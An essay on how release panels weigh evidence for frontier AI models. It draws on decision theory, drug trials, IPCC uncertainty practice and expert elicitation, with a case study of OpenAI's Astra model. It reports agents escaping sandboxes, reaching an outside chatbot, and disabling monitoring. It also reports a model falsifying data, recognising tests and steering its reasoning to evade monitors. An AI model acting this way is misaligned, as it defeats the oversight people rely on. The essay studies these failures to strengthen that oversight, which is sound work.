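OpenAI already uses limited release for some dangerous abilities. According to 日本時事新聞, it offers stronger capabilities to vetted specialists through Daybreak for cyber defence and Rosalind for the life sciences. This gives defenders and researchers much of the benefit while making misuse harder, if the vetting works.

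Asking for more evidence is also an established practice at OpenAI. Zico Kolter, who chairs the board's Safety and Security Committee, testified in the Musk v. Altman trial that the committee had twice formally asked OpenAI to delay models. It had asked many other times for information or more data before its final review, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign concerned with OpenAI's nonprofit oversight. The committee has evidently been more active before releases than OpenAI's written framework requires.

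A request for more evidence needs a date and a named test, or it can become a no-go for which nobody takes responsibility. Conditions make it easy for a divided panel to agree, but they can amount to an unconditional go. A condition such as "continue to monitor the model" may require nothing that the company wasn't already planning to do. Members should ask whether they would still vote "go" if the company failed to meet a condition, because a condition that wouldn't change their vote is only advice.

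### Separate approvals at each stage

Some dangerous models would never come before an external release panel. 日本時事新聞 reported that the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face breach was a research model that OpenAI had no plans to release.

OpenAI requires safety reviews between research, staff use and external release. Reviewers have to answer different questions each time because the company relies on different protections at each stage. During research, it depends mainly on isolation and monitoring, since it does not think alignment alone can yet prevent harm. Reviewers so need to know whether the isolation works and how fast staff can step in when it doesn't. On 20 September, an agent in training exploited a network flaw to send questions to an outside chatbot. Monitors detected this within 15 minutes, but stopping the job took two and a half hours, according to 日本時事新聞.

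Once staff use a model for ordinary work, isolation offers much less protection, and the question becomes whether the model behaves well with its wider access. OpenAI tests for particular failures, such as evading security restrictions, and replays records of past work in Codex, its coding assistant, to see how the new model behaves. According to *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026), OpenAI required an alignment evaluation of its Astra model before wider internal use. A mandatory test is useful, but someone still has to decide what counts as passing and what to do about a borderline result.

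External release brings in many more users, some of whom will try to misuse the model. At this stage, OpenAI adds automated attacks on the safeguards, and outside testing for its most capable models. It also reviews the alerts its monitors raised during internal use as evidence for the external release decision.

Limited use of a model can provide evidence that is hard to get in any other way. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained to work on long tasks. The model failed in new ways that the existing tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access and used the failures to build new tests. A single decision before public release, based only on the original tests, might have exposed many more people to those failures.

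Internal deployment has its own risks, though, so the panel should not treat it as a safe trial before public release. Staff are more trustworthy than the public, but a model deployed internally has access to more sensitive systems. Anthropic claims in its August report that misalignment is more likely to cause a catastrophe through internal use than through external use. If this is right, approving internal deployment needs at least as much scrutiny as approving public release.

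## How much evidence a "go" requires

The evidence a panel should demand depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. Suppose that releasing a model brings a benefit B if the model is safe and a loss L if it is not, and that refusing brings neither. If the probability of harm is p, the expected gain from release is (1 − p)B and the expected loss is pL. The gain is larger only when p is below B/(B + L).

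If the benefit and the loss are the same size, this threshold is 50%. If the loss is a thousand times the benefit, it is about 0.1%. OpenAI's definition of severe harm starts at hundreds of billions of dollars, so a release worth $500 million that risked a $500 billion disaster would have this ratio. A panel member who thought such a model was 99% likely to be safe should vote against releasing it, because a 1% risk is about ten times the threshold.

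B and L should count only what the release changes. If an existing model does most of the same work, B is small. If attackers can get the same help from a competitor's model, L is smaller, although every company can make that argument about the others. Both quantities should cover everyone affected. A company that collected the whole benefit but bore only a tenth of the loss would accept a risk of about 1% where the public should accept 0.1%.

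### The value of waiting

The rule assumes that the panel has to decide now, but the panel can often order another test. Suppose again that L is a thousand times B, and that another test would catch 90% of dangerous models and wrongly fail 10% of safe ones. The table shows how much the test is worth for three starting estimates of the risk.

| Probability of harm before the test | Best choice without the test | After a pass | After a fail | Value of the test |
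|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | No-go | 0.02%, so go | 1.8%, so no-go | 0.70 B |
| 0.05% | Go | 0.006%, so go | 0.45%, so no-go | 0.35 B |
| 0.001% | Go | 0.0001%, so go | 0.009%, so go | Nothing |

In the second row, the risk is already below the threshold, but the panel should wait if the delay would lose less than about a third of the benefit. In the third row, even a failed test would leave the risk below 0.1%, so the panel would release the model whatever the result, and the test would only waste time. A panel that asks for more evidence should therefore name the results that would change its decision.

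Waiting is worth more when a release is hard to undo. A company can withdraw a model from its own servers, but it can't recall one that outsiders have downloaded.

### What drug regulators demand

Drug trials show how much the right standard can vary. A trial conventionally allows a 2.5% chance that an ineffective drug will pass. In *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (2019), Leah Isakov, Andrew Lo and Vahid Montazerhodjat examined whether this was the right figure for 25 of the most lethal diseases. They used US data on the burden of each disease to weigh the harm from approving an ineffective drug against the harm from rejecting an effective one, and found the error rate that minimised the expected harm.

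For pancreatic cancer, which is usually fatal and has few good treatments, the best error rate was between 23.9% and 27.8%, compared with 1.2% to 1.5% for prostate cancer. The conventional 2.5% was therefore too strict for pancreatic cancer by a factor of about ten and too lenient for prostate cancer by a factor of nearly two.

An AI panel could likewise ask for less evidence before giving a model to security staff who urgently need it than before giving it to everyone. But the comparison is limited, because a cancer drug's side effects fall on patients who agreed to take it, while a cyberattack or epidemic that a model helped cause would mostly harm people who had never used the model.

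US law requires "substantial evidence" that a drug works, from "adequate and well-controlled investigations". The FDA long took the plural to mean at least two trials, although a 1997 law let it accept one trial with confirmatory evidence. In February 2026, FDA officials Vinay Prasad and Martin Makary made this the default for new drugs, announcing the change in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval* (*New England Journal of Medicine*).

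Requiring a second trial greatly reduces the share of ineffective drugs among those that pass. An ineffective drug has a 1 in 40 chance of passing one trial at the 2.5% level and a 1 in 1,600 chance of passing two independent ones. Suppose only one in ten candidate drugs works and a trial detects 80% of those that do. About 22% of the drugs that passed one trial would be ineffective, compared with less than 1% of those that passed two. Confirmatory evidence accepted in place of a second trial has to reduce the risk of error by as much as that trial would have.

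The example also shows that a test's error rate is different from the chance that its conclusion is wrong. An AI deployment panel can make the same mistake if it reads "this test misses 5% of dangerous models" as "this model has a 5% chance of being dangerous". The second figure also depends on how likely the danger was before the test.

### What clean tests can prove

AI evaluators often report that a model never misbehaved in a set of tests. If the model's true failure rate is f, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − f)^n. This chance falls to 5% when f is about 3/n, so n trials without a failure put the failure rate below about 3/n with 95% confidence. James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand explained this "rule of three" to doctors in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* (1983).

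By this rule, 300 trials without a failure support a claim that the failure rate is below 1%, and 3,000 support a claim of below 0.1%. A single failure among the 3,000 would raise the limit to about 0.16%.

The 0.1% from 3,000 clean trials is an upper bound on how often the model fails per use, while the 0.1% threshold in the decision rule applies to the chance that the whole deployment ends in catastrophe. Over a million uses, a failure rate of 0.1% would mean about a thousand failures. To keep the chance of even one failure below 0.1%, the rate would have to be below one in a billion, and showing that would take about three billion clean trials. Most failures would do little damage, so the panel also needs to know how often a failure leads to catastrophe, which the trials do not measure.

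The trials also have to be independent and resemble real use. If evaluators run 30 scenarios 100 times each, and the model nearly always does the same thing in a given scenario, the 3,000 runs count as only about 30 independent trials and support a limit of only about 10%. Attackers make the problem worse because they look for the unusual requests that work.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives unusually detailed figures for the model, which the company released in September 2026. Staff took 54,218 past internal coding tasks and had Astra produce the next step in each, with another model simulating the tools. A monitor flagged 34 of the results as serious misbehaviour, such as disabling a monitoring system, compared with 73 for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. It flagged none as part of a broader misaligned plan.

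By the rule of three, the rate of such plans is below about one in 18,000 tasks. This is a strong result for a safety test, but it is still consistent with 55 cases in a million tasks. The bound also holds only if the monitor would have recognised a plan. The monitor relied on Astra's written reasoning, which OpenAI found less revealing than Sol's.

This evidence is weaker still if the model can recognise tests. If it always behaves well when it notices a test, only the trials in which it didn't notice show how it behaves otherwise. If it notices half the time, 3,000 clean trials count as only 1,500 and the upper limit on its failure rate doubles to 0.2%, while if it notices every time, none of the trials count.

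Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had three days to test a near-final version of Astra. Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs of a simulated research task, and in none of 20,000 runs where the prompt explained the harm that false data would do. Taken alone, the second result would put the rate below 0.015%. But in Apollo's tests, Astra's reasoning mentioned being evaluated in about half the samples at the highest reasoning setting. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way.

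OpenAI tried to correct for test awareness in the coding tasks by looking only at those where neither model mentioned a test. Astra still received about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. Test awareness is therefore less likely to explain the improvement, although a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

A second evaluator may find what the first one missed. OpenAI gave Astra very difficult hacking problems and planted a tempting target outside the assigned task. Astra never attacked the target, while Sol did in about 55% of runs. The UK AI Security Institute then used a different simulation, in which the model seemed to have internet access by accident. When the instructions did not mention the internet, Astra went beyond its assigned task in 60 of 499 runs, for instance by trying to insert malicious code into an outside project. When the instructions ruled out internet access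 more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500.

Astra often suspected that the institute's environment was simulated, so it might have been more careful with real targets. The institute did not know how much this mattered, but noted that other companies' models had exceeded their permitted limits in real incidents after wrongly concluding that parts of their environment were fake. A panel should therefore be slow to dismiss bad results because the model suspected a test, even if it discounts good results for that reason.

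A model may fail a test of dangerous abilities only because the test was weak, so OpenAI treats its capability results as a lower bound on what a model can do. Successes can mislead too. In one hacking test, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given and succeeded by recalling a different one.

### Who has to prove what

When the tests leave a panel unsure, the decision depends on the burden of proof. In OpenAI's handling of Astra, that burden differed between two parts of the same decision.

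On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. A model reaches this threshold if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets when given only a broad goal. Without waiting for proof, the company put Astra in isolated test environments, restricted its network access and paused any internal work on the model that did not meet the new security requirements (OpenAI, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026).

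OpenAI also told the Trump administration that it would delay the release, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). The isolation was urgently needed because, as *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* (Constantin, 2026) reported, OpenAI's test agents had escaped their environments at least three times in three weeks, with safeguards deliberately lowered.

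This caution delayed training and required extra computing power. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for deployment. The largest planned run stayed on hold longer, until 28 August. Monitoring alone used roughly 20% as much computing power as the use being monitored. OpenAI applied the same burden of proof to its most serious alerts, and staff are expected to stop the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false.

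By 1 September, OpenAI had concluded that Astra did meet the Critical threshold. Its experts had asked Astra to attack a widely used browser and the core of an operating system, without suggesting how. After 29 hours, Astra broke into a version of the browser that turned out to lack some of the usual protections. It took another 12 hours to break into the official release, and up to 12 hours to gain full control of the operating system from an ordinary account.

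The outside evidence was more mixed. Irregular, a security company, found that Astra solved 86 of 226 difficult challenges, compared with 34 for Sol, but saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. A panel that required proof of Critical ability could have argued that one browser and one operating system were not "many" systems. Given the doubt, OpenAI chose stronger safeguards.

As a precaution, OpenAI also treated Astra as having High biological capability. Astra often refused to answer questions in the biology tests, which would have made it look less capable than it was, so OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer. This raised its score on a test of practical laboratory knowledge from 63% to 90%, above the expert baseline of 80%. With refusals counted this way, Astra passed three of four biology tests.

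The burden was less clear for the safeguards. OpenAI's framework requires them to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, but sets no numerical threshold. On 1 September, OpenAI stated that Astra's safeguards met this standard, and released the model two days later. It published the full system card on the day of release, so the public could not challenge the evidence before the release.

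Some of that evidence was encouraging. Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, up from 59% for Sol. But refusals alone would not stop a patient attacker. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker who tried ten times would have about a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. OpenAI also uses classifiers that look for misuse and restricts accounts it considers risky, so the real chance should be lower, but measuring how much lower would require testing all the layers together.

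It was harder to judge whether OpenAI would notice if Astra itself behaved badly. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on the day of release, acknowledged that Astra could sometimes evade the company's monitors when told to. The UK institute found that Astra could follow instructions about what to write in its reasoning 93% of the time, compared with 48% for Sol. Astra could also solve much harder mathematics problems than Sol without writing any reasoning.

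OpenAI released Astra mainly because it considered the model better aligned than Sol and saw monitoring as a second layer of protection. It had some evidence that monitoring still worked. Highly destructive actions would probably be visible even without the model's reasoning, and a monitor caught Astra every time it tried to solve a hard mathematics problem secretly during another task. However, the evidence for better alignment came largely from tests that Astra might have recognised as tests. OpenAI had restricted Astra in August because it could not rule out a dangerous ability. A panel that applied the same standard to the safeguards would have had to ask whether OpenAI could rule out serious misbehaviour that its monitors would miss, and might have wanted a longer period of internal use before release.

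OpenAI applied a stricter standard to Astra's strongest cyber abilities. It limited advanced security work to a small group of testers and planned to admit more defenders later. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), the restrictions would also stop some agencies and businesses from finding flaws in their own systems.

In November, *People must remain in control of the future*, by Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and OpenAI, called for limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. The proposal would put the burden of proof on all developers, who would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards at each successive threshold before going further. OpenAI wants the first check to cover how well people can monitor a model, an area in which Astra had got worse. It suggests using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, to help decide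 when a model has reached a threshold.

The proposal does not set the first threshold or specify what evidence would pass the check. Stephen Downes (2026), in a commentary also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, called it "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits". That is too harsh, because a rule under which the developer loses if the evidence is inconclusive is still a limit. But if the developer also judges whether its evidence is good enough, the limit may be weak in practice.

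A draft law that Anthropic circulated in the US Congress would instead put the burden of proof on the government. The government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Politico published the confidential text in October 2026. Safety advocates considered the bill weaker than the main one already before Congress.

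Suppose officials and the company agreed that a model had a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe within two years. If the loss would be a thousand times the benefit, the decision rule would forbid release by a wide margin. The government would probably still lose in court, since a 1% chance over two years is hard to describe as imminent. It would also have to build its case mostly from evidence the company holds.

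Officials who could block any model on suspicion might use this power against companies they disliked. That is a good reason to make the government prove something, and a court is a reasonable safeguard. But who carries the burden of proof is a separate matter from how much they have to prove. A law could keep the court and require the government to show only reasonable grounds to think that the risk exceeds a stated level. It could also let officials delay a release briefly while the company produces its evidence.

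The argument for protecting the developer from the state does not apply to a panel inside a company. The developer chose to build the model, holds the evidence and can usually run another test, so it should have to show that release is safe enough. The night before the Challenger launch, NASA's managers in effect reversed this burden of proof by leaving engineers who had doubts to prove that flying was unsafe.

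### How reviewers test a safety case

Since no realistic number of clean tests can rule out a rare catastrophe, a developer also needs to argue that one is unlikely, which it can do in a safety case. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" for frontier training and accepts that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power will be difficult. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes them as "defensible" arguments, and a reviewer's job is to check whether they hold up against objections.

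*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports that six reviewers, from a London university and two AI governance organisations, each spent about a day a week for three months on a single safety case. Google DeepMind had published the safety case to show that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing goals its developers did not intend.

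The argument has two steps. First, to cause severe harm in this way, a model would need both the stealth of a top human expert and enough situational awareness, meaning an understanding of its own position and surroundings. Second, tests showed that Gemini lacked at least one of these. If both steps are right, nobody has to prove that the model's goals are good, which would be much harder.

The reviewers first read the case separately and noted their concerns. They then worked out which system and decision the case covered, made their own list of ways the model could cause harm, and checked each step of the case for "defeaters", which are reasons to doubt it. Finally, they wrote arguments for the opposite conclusion. Listing harms independently is useful because a reviewer who starts from the developer's list will probably miss what the developer missed.

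Many of the problems the reviewers found concerned the case's terms and purpose rather than test scores. The case did not define "severe harm", so the reviewers defined it as a single incident causing more than $1 billion in losses, at least 100 deaths or thousands of casualties. They could not tell whether "the model" included tools and long-term memory, or whether "internal deployment" meant a few research teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. They also did not know whether Google DeepMind had used the case to decide on deployment or had written it as research.

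The reviewers' most serious objection was to the first step. Google DeepMind argued that ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled people from doing severe harm, so a model under similar oversight would need exceptional stealth. The reviewers found little support for this beyond a short analogy with human employees, and they cited two accidents as counterexamples. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers and cost the UK alone an estimated $2 billion or more. In 2012, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders in 45 minutes, and the firm lost over $460 million.

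Knight Capital is the weaker example, because its loss was less than half of the reviewers' own threshold for severe harm. The CrowdStrike losses exceeded that threshold. Both accidents show that one bad change can get through ordinary checks and cause enormous damage, and a model with the right access might need only one. They do not show that a scheming model would succeed, because neither company was hiding anything. The objection is to the claim that severe harm requires stealth, so better scores on the stealth tests would not answer it.

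The reviewers also asked how long the case would remain valid. Developers want models to understand their situation better because that makes the models more useful, so ordinary progress would gradually undermine the argument. The reviewers recommended that the case state which observed behaviour would invalidate it. A release panel could turn that statement into a condition of approval.

The reviewers had little contact with Google DeepMind and did not see its internal engineering documents, which might have answered some of their questions. They praised the company for setting out its argument more explicitly than most developers do, but the review still took about four person-months. A release panel may have only a few weeks. It could save time by reviewing the argument before training ends, while the definitions and assumptions are still easy to change, and then adding the final test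 results.

Two reviewers tried to weigh the evidence formally by estimating how much more likely each test result would be if the claim were true than if it were false. They found that the exercise helped them think about the evidence, but its outputs were not directly useful.

### When the numbers are guesses

One objection to the decision rule is that nobody can measure the chance that a new model will cause a catastrophe, and the benefit and the loss are nearly as hard to estimate. If one member puts the risk at 0.01% and another at 1%, a threshold of 0.1% doesn't help the panel decide who is right. A company that wants to release the model can also adjust its guesses until the rule permits release.

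Even the thresholds for individual tests involve a good deal of judgement. OpenAI set provisional pass marks for its new tests of Critical biological ability partly by surveying 14 outside experts, and acknowledged that setting them was difficult. Astra fell short of every mark, but a different group of experts might have chosen different ones.

A panel that leaves out the numbers still has to judge how the possible loss compares with the benefit. A member who thinks there is a 1% chance of catastrophe and votes "go" is accepting that the loss would be less than 99 times the benefit. If the member states this, colleagues can ask whether they really believe it. A member who just calls the risk "acceptable" is making a similar judgement without showing it to colleagues.

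Rough risk estimates can be enough for a decision. If the members' estimates run from 0.001% to 0.01% and the threshold is 0.1%, the panel can say "go" without settling their differences. If the estimates fall on both sides of the threshold, the disagreement matters, and the panel can look for a test that would narrow it.

The rule is least useful for the worst outcomes. If L includes human extinction, some members will treat it as practically infinite, which pushes the threshold so close to zero that they could never approve anything. Others will assign it a large but finite value, and their answer will depend almost entirely on that value. For these risks, it makes more sense to set a maximum acceptable probability in advance, as aviation regulators do for catastrophic accidents. The panel would still need judgement to choose the number, but it would choose before knowing which model was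 under review.

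## How a panel states and combines uncertain judgements

Once a panel has set a maximum acceptable risk, its members have to say how high they think the risk is. If two members call a catastrophe "unlikely", but one means a one in five chance and the other means one in ten thousand, they will think they agree. Members who use numbers will usually find that they disagree, and someone then has to turn their estimates into a statement that the release authority can use.

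### The IPCC's scale

*Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) sets out the IPCC's rules for expressing uncertainty. Under these rules, author teams first assess the support for a finding. They rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust, based on its type, amount, quality and consistency, and they rate the degree of agreement as low, medium or high.

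The team then uses its ratings of evidence and agreement to choose a level of confidence, from very low to very high. There is no formula for this, but better evidence and more agreement should lead to higher confidence. If evidence is limited and agreement is low, the team reports only those two ratings. Confidence describes how well founded a finding is, not a probability. For example, someone can have very high confidence that a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads.

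Probability comes last. The team may give a likelihood for an event only if its confidence is high or very high, and it uses these terms:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The ranges overlap, so an event with a 95% probability is both "likely" and "very likely". If the team can give a more precise range, it should use that instead of a term. It should not write "about as likely as not" when it means "we don't know".

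An AI panel could use the same steps for the claim that GPT-6 Astra will break its limits less often in ordinary use than the earlier Sol did. The evidence is plentiful and includes OpenAI's tens of thousands of replayed coding tasks. But Astra may have recognised the tests, and the UK AI Security Institute drew out misbehaviour that OpenAI's simulation had not. The panel might therefore rate the evidence as medium. It might rate agreement as low, since OpenAI considered Astra better aligned while Apollo Research thought its own results were not substantial evidence either way. These ratings would justify low or perhaps medium confidence, and no likelihood term.

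The narrower claim that OpenAI's monitor flagged Astra less often than Sol on the replayed tasks is a fact, and Mastrandrea and colleagues let authors state such findings without qualifiers. Nearly all the doubt comes from applying the test results to ordinary use, and the panel should say so.

The IPCC's scale has two weaknesses for release decisions. First, its lowest term, "exceptionally unlikely", covers everything from 0 to 1%. If the most the panel can accept is 0.1%, the term applies both to acceptable risks and to risks up to ten times too high. Second, IPCC assessments can leave out a probability, but a release authority has to act anyway. If the panel gives no number because its confidence is low, an executive will have to guess one, so it is better for the panel to give a wide range.

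### How readers understand the terms

For *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel* (2009), the psychologist David Budescu and colleagues showed people sentences from the IPCC's 2007 report and asked what probability each uncertainty term conveyed. The answers differed significantly from the IPCC's official definitions, even when readers had access to those definitions.

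In a larger experiment, published in 2014, Budescu and colleagues tested people in 24 countries. Readers tended to pull the terms towards 50%, taking "very likely" to mean something less likely than intended and "very unlikely" something more likely. Some participants saw numbers beside the words, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)". In a summary for the IPCC (2016), Budescu reported that these readers came closer to the official meanings, varied less and distinguished the terms better. According to Fordham University, the numbers helped most with the most extreme terms, doubling the rate of correct readings.

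The same misreading could lead an executive to block a safe model by taking "very unlikely to cause severe harm" to mean a 25% chance, or to release a dangerous one by taking "very likely to help attackers" to mean 70%. Executives may do better than the public did in these experiments, but printing the number each time takes a panel almost no effort. Mastrandrea and colleagues also suggest giving both sides of a probability, because a 10% chance of dying sounds worse than a 90% chance of surviving.

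### The ice sheet missing from the headline

Good wording cannot help if the panel leaves the most serious risk out of its estimate. The IPCC did something similar in its 2007 projections of sea level rise.

The West Antarctic ice sheet holds enough ice to raise sea level by about five metres. In 2001, the IPCC judged a major loss of this ice before 2100 to be very unlikely. Scientists then saw parts of the ice sheet change much faster than their models predicted, so the IPCC's 2007 report had to deal with a process that scientists could observe but not model.

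*Climate change prediction* (Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues, 2013) describes four options open to the authors who were projecting sea-level rise. They could have used the existing models with a warning, published several rough estimates with a discussion of each, or presented their figure as a probable lower bound. Instead, they added up the contributions they could calculate reasonably well, such as the expansion of warming seawater, and assumed that the ice would keep flowing at roughly its recent rate.

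This gave a range of 18 to 59 cm by the 2090s, labelled in a column heading as excluding "future rapid dynamical changes in ice flow". According to the accompanying text, faster flow could add 10 to 20 cm to the upper figures, larger values were possible, and no upper bound could be given.

Many readers noticed only the range. Some news articles reported that the IPCC had lowered its projection to 59 cm from 88 cm, the highest figure in the 2001 report. The oceanographer Stefan Rahmstorf, who was in the German delegation, explained on the climate science blog RealClimate (2007) that the two figures were not comparable, because the 88 cm included some uncertainty about ice that the 59 cm left out. The expected rise had hardly changed, and the published range had narrowed even though scientists had become less sure about the ice. Germany had proposed taking the ice-flow assumption out of the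 table so that readers could see what the range covered, but no other delegation supported this.

*The Limits of Consensus* (Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues, 2007) argued that the IPCC's emphasis on agreement draws attention to expected outcomes, and that policymakers then anchor on the published numbers and overlook more extreme possibilities. The paper pointed out that the IPCC could have asked experts for estimates when the models failed.

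O'Reilly, Oreskes and Oppenheimer (2012), in *The rapid disintegration of projections*, interviewed people involved and studied IPCC documents. They found that the earlier consensus collapsed mainly because of the new observations, but that the way the IPCC had organised its chapters and writing teams made the uncertainty worse. No interviewee mentioned pressure to reach a consensus, which weakens the idea that anyone forced the IPCC authors to agree, although a group can avoid a contested number without being told to. O'Reilly and colleagues noted that the IPCC authors could have published the full range of estimates along with their disagreement, as other IPCC teams had done.

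Solomon, Alley and colleagues, in *A closer look at the IPCC report* (2008), replied that Oppenheimer and colleagues had made "several misleading statements". According to Skeptical Science's summary, they argued that the report had openly said there was no consensus on how much fast ice loss might add to sea-level rise. The IPCC also had little to work with, because much of the research on rough estimates had not yet passed peer review. A number with no sound basis might also have misled people, and some observers thought it courageous to refuse to give one.

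The defence is fair as far as honesty goes, since the report did contain the warning. But the published number left out the additional ice loss, the warning about that loss gave no estimate of its size, and the number was much easier to repeat. Some careful users did allow for more ice loss. For example, the United Kingdom's 2009 assessment developed its own high-end scenario, according to *Communicating future sea-level rise uncertainty and ambiguity to assessment users* (Kopp, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2023).

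The IPCC has since changed its approach. In 2013, it again gave a "likely" range and warned that Antarctic ice could add several tenths of a metre. Kopp and colleagues looked at five regional assessments that used these figures without an IPCC author's help. Four took "likely" to mean 90%, although the IPCC meant about 66%. Only one cited the warning as a reason to consider extra ice loss.

For its 2021 report, the IPCC calculated several probability distributions for sea-level rise, using different methods of modelling the ice. It combined the methods in which it had medium confidence into one range. It also published a wider, low-confidence range that included a disputed theory about collapsing ice cliffs and a formal survey of experts. Each range ran from the lowest 17th percentile of any method to the highest 83rd percentile, so disagreement between methods widened the range instead of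 being averaged out. According to RealClimate, the summary for policymakers also said that a rise approaching two metres by 2100 under very high emissions "cannot be ruled out".

An AI panel could easily repeat the 2007 mistake. Its members might agree on a 0.02% risk of catastrophe from misuse but not on how to estimate the risk that the model is secretly misaligned. Reporting only "0.02%" might then leave out most of the danger. The panel should state the omission in the same sentence as the number and add a rough range for the missing risk, even if it has low confidence in that range.

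The 2021 approach would also help a divided panel. Suppose half the members trust the tests and put the risk between 0.01% and 0.05%, while the other half think the model recognised the tests and put it between 0.1% and 1%. An average would hide this split, so the panel should report both ranges and explain that they differ because members disagree about whether the model recognised the tests.

### Estimating separately before conferring

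Mastrandrea and colleagues warn that groups tend to converge on a view and become overconfident in it. They suggest that members write down their own estimates before any discussion, since otherwise the group may neglect important views and settle on too narrow a range.

The Delphi method, which dates from the 1950s and 1960s, turns this advice into a procedure. Experts answer the same questions privately and give their reasons. An organiser shows everyone the spread of answers and the reasons, without names, and the experts may revise their estimates. This usually continues for two or three rounds. The aim is to reduce groupthink and the influence of dominant personalities, according to *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025). But even anonymous experts can move towards the middle of the group's estimates simply to be closer to the others, so the organiser should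 check whether those who moved gave a new reason.

The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate) keeps the private estimates but lets the experts talk. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes a version for AI. Each expert studies the material and makes a private estimate with a written reason. The organisers collate the answers and focus the discussion on the largest disagreements. The experts then make a second estimate, without having to agree or change their minds, and the organisers combine these second estimates into a final result.

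In the IDEA protocol, experts give four numbers per question: the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best guess, and how sure they are that the true value lies in that range. Suppose an expert predicts between 10 and 30 successful attacks a year, with a best guess of 18, and is 60% sure of that range. To compare this with other experts' 90% ranges, an organiser can multiply the distance from the best guess to each end by 90/60. The lower end moves from 8 below the best guess to 12 below, and the upper end from 12 above to 18 above, giving a range of 6 to 36.

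This process takes a lot of work. For *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), nine cybersecurity experts estimated how AI would change the risk from various kinds of attack. One model, of ransomware attacks on smaller businesses, had ten risk factors, and the experts had to judge each at five levels of AI ability. That required 50 sets of estimates, or 200 numbers, from each expert for that model alone. A release panel with a few weeks to decide should use IDEA only for the two or three numbers that could change its decision.

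*Scalable Delphi* (2026) explores replacing the experts with language models, which could make a panel's work cheaper. The panel would then be relying on AI to judge the risks of AI. In one earlier study, language models' ratings of scenarios also correlated only moderately with people's.

### Weighting experts by their accuracy

If an organiser simply averages the estimates, a careless expert counts as much as a careful one. Roger Cooke, a mathematician who specialises in risk, developed a method that gives more weight to experts who do well on questions with known answers.

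The organiser picks perhaps ten or more of these calibration questions from the experts' own field, and the experts must not know the answers. For each quantity, an expert gives a low figure that they think has a 5% chance of being above the true value, a middle figure with a 50% chance, and a high figure with a 95% chance. If the expert's probabilities are sound, then out of every 20 true values, about one will fall below the low figure, nine between the low and middle figures, nine between the middle and high figures, and one above the high figure.

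Cooke's calibration score is roughly the probability that an expert with sound probabilities would, by chance, depart from the expected pattern at least as much as the real expert did. The information score is higher for narrower ranges, because anyone can capture the truth with a wide enough range. An expert's weight is the product of the two scores, and experts with very poor calibration may get no weight.

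The table shows two invented experts who each answered ten questions.

| | Expert A | Expert B |
|---|---|---|
| True values below the low figure | 1 | 3 |
| Between the low and middle figures | 4 | 2 |
| Between the middle and high figures | 5 | 2 |
| Above the high figure | 0 | 3 |
| Calibration score | 0.68 | 0.002 |
| Information score | 1 | 2 |
| Share of the weight | 99.5% | 0.5% |

B gave narrower ranges, but six of the ten true values fell outside them, when only about one should have. If A then puts the risk of a serious accident at 1% and B puts it at 0.1%, a simple average gives 0.55%, while Cooke's weights give almost exactly 1%.

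Abigail Colson and Cooke tested the method on 33 studies in *Cross Validation for the Classical Model of Structured Expert Judgment* (2017). When they scored it on the same questions that had set the weights, it beat equal weighting in all but one study. That test favours the method, so they also set the weights with 80% of the questions and scored the results on the rest. It still beat equal weighting on the combined score in 26 of the 33 studies, a result that would occur by chance only about one time in a thousand.

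However, the method beat equal weighting because its ranges were much narrower. On calibration alone, it did somewhat worse on the held-out questions. Someone who needs a useful central estimate may accept this, but a release panel worries most about extreme outcomes, which a slightly too narrow range may leave out. A cautious panel could calculate the result with both sets of weights and check whether the decision changes.

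### What experts say about AI risk

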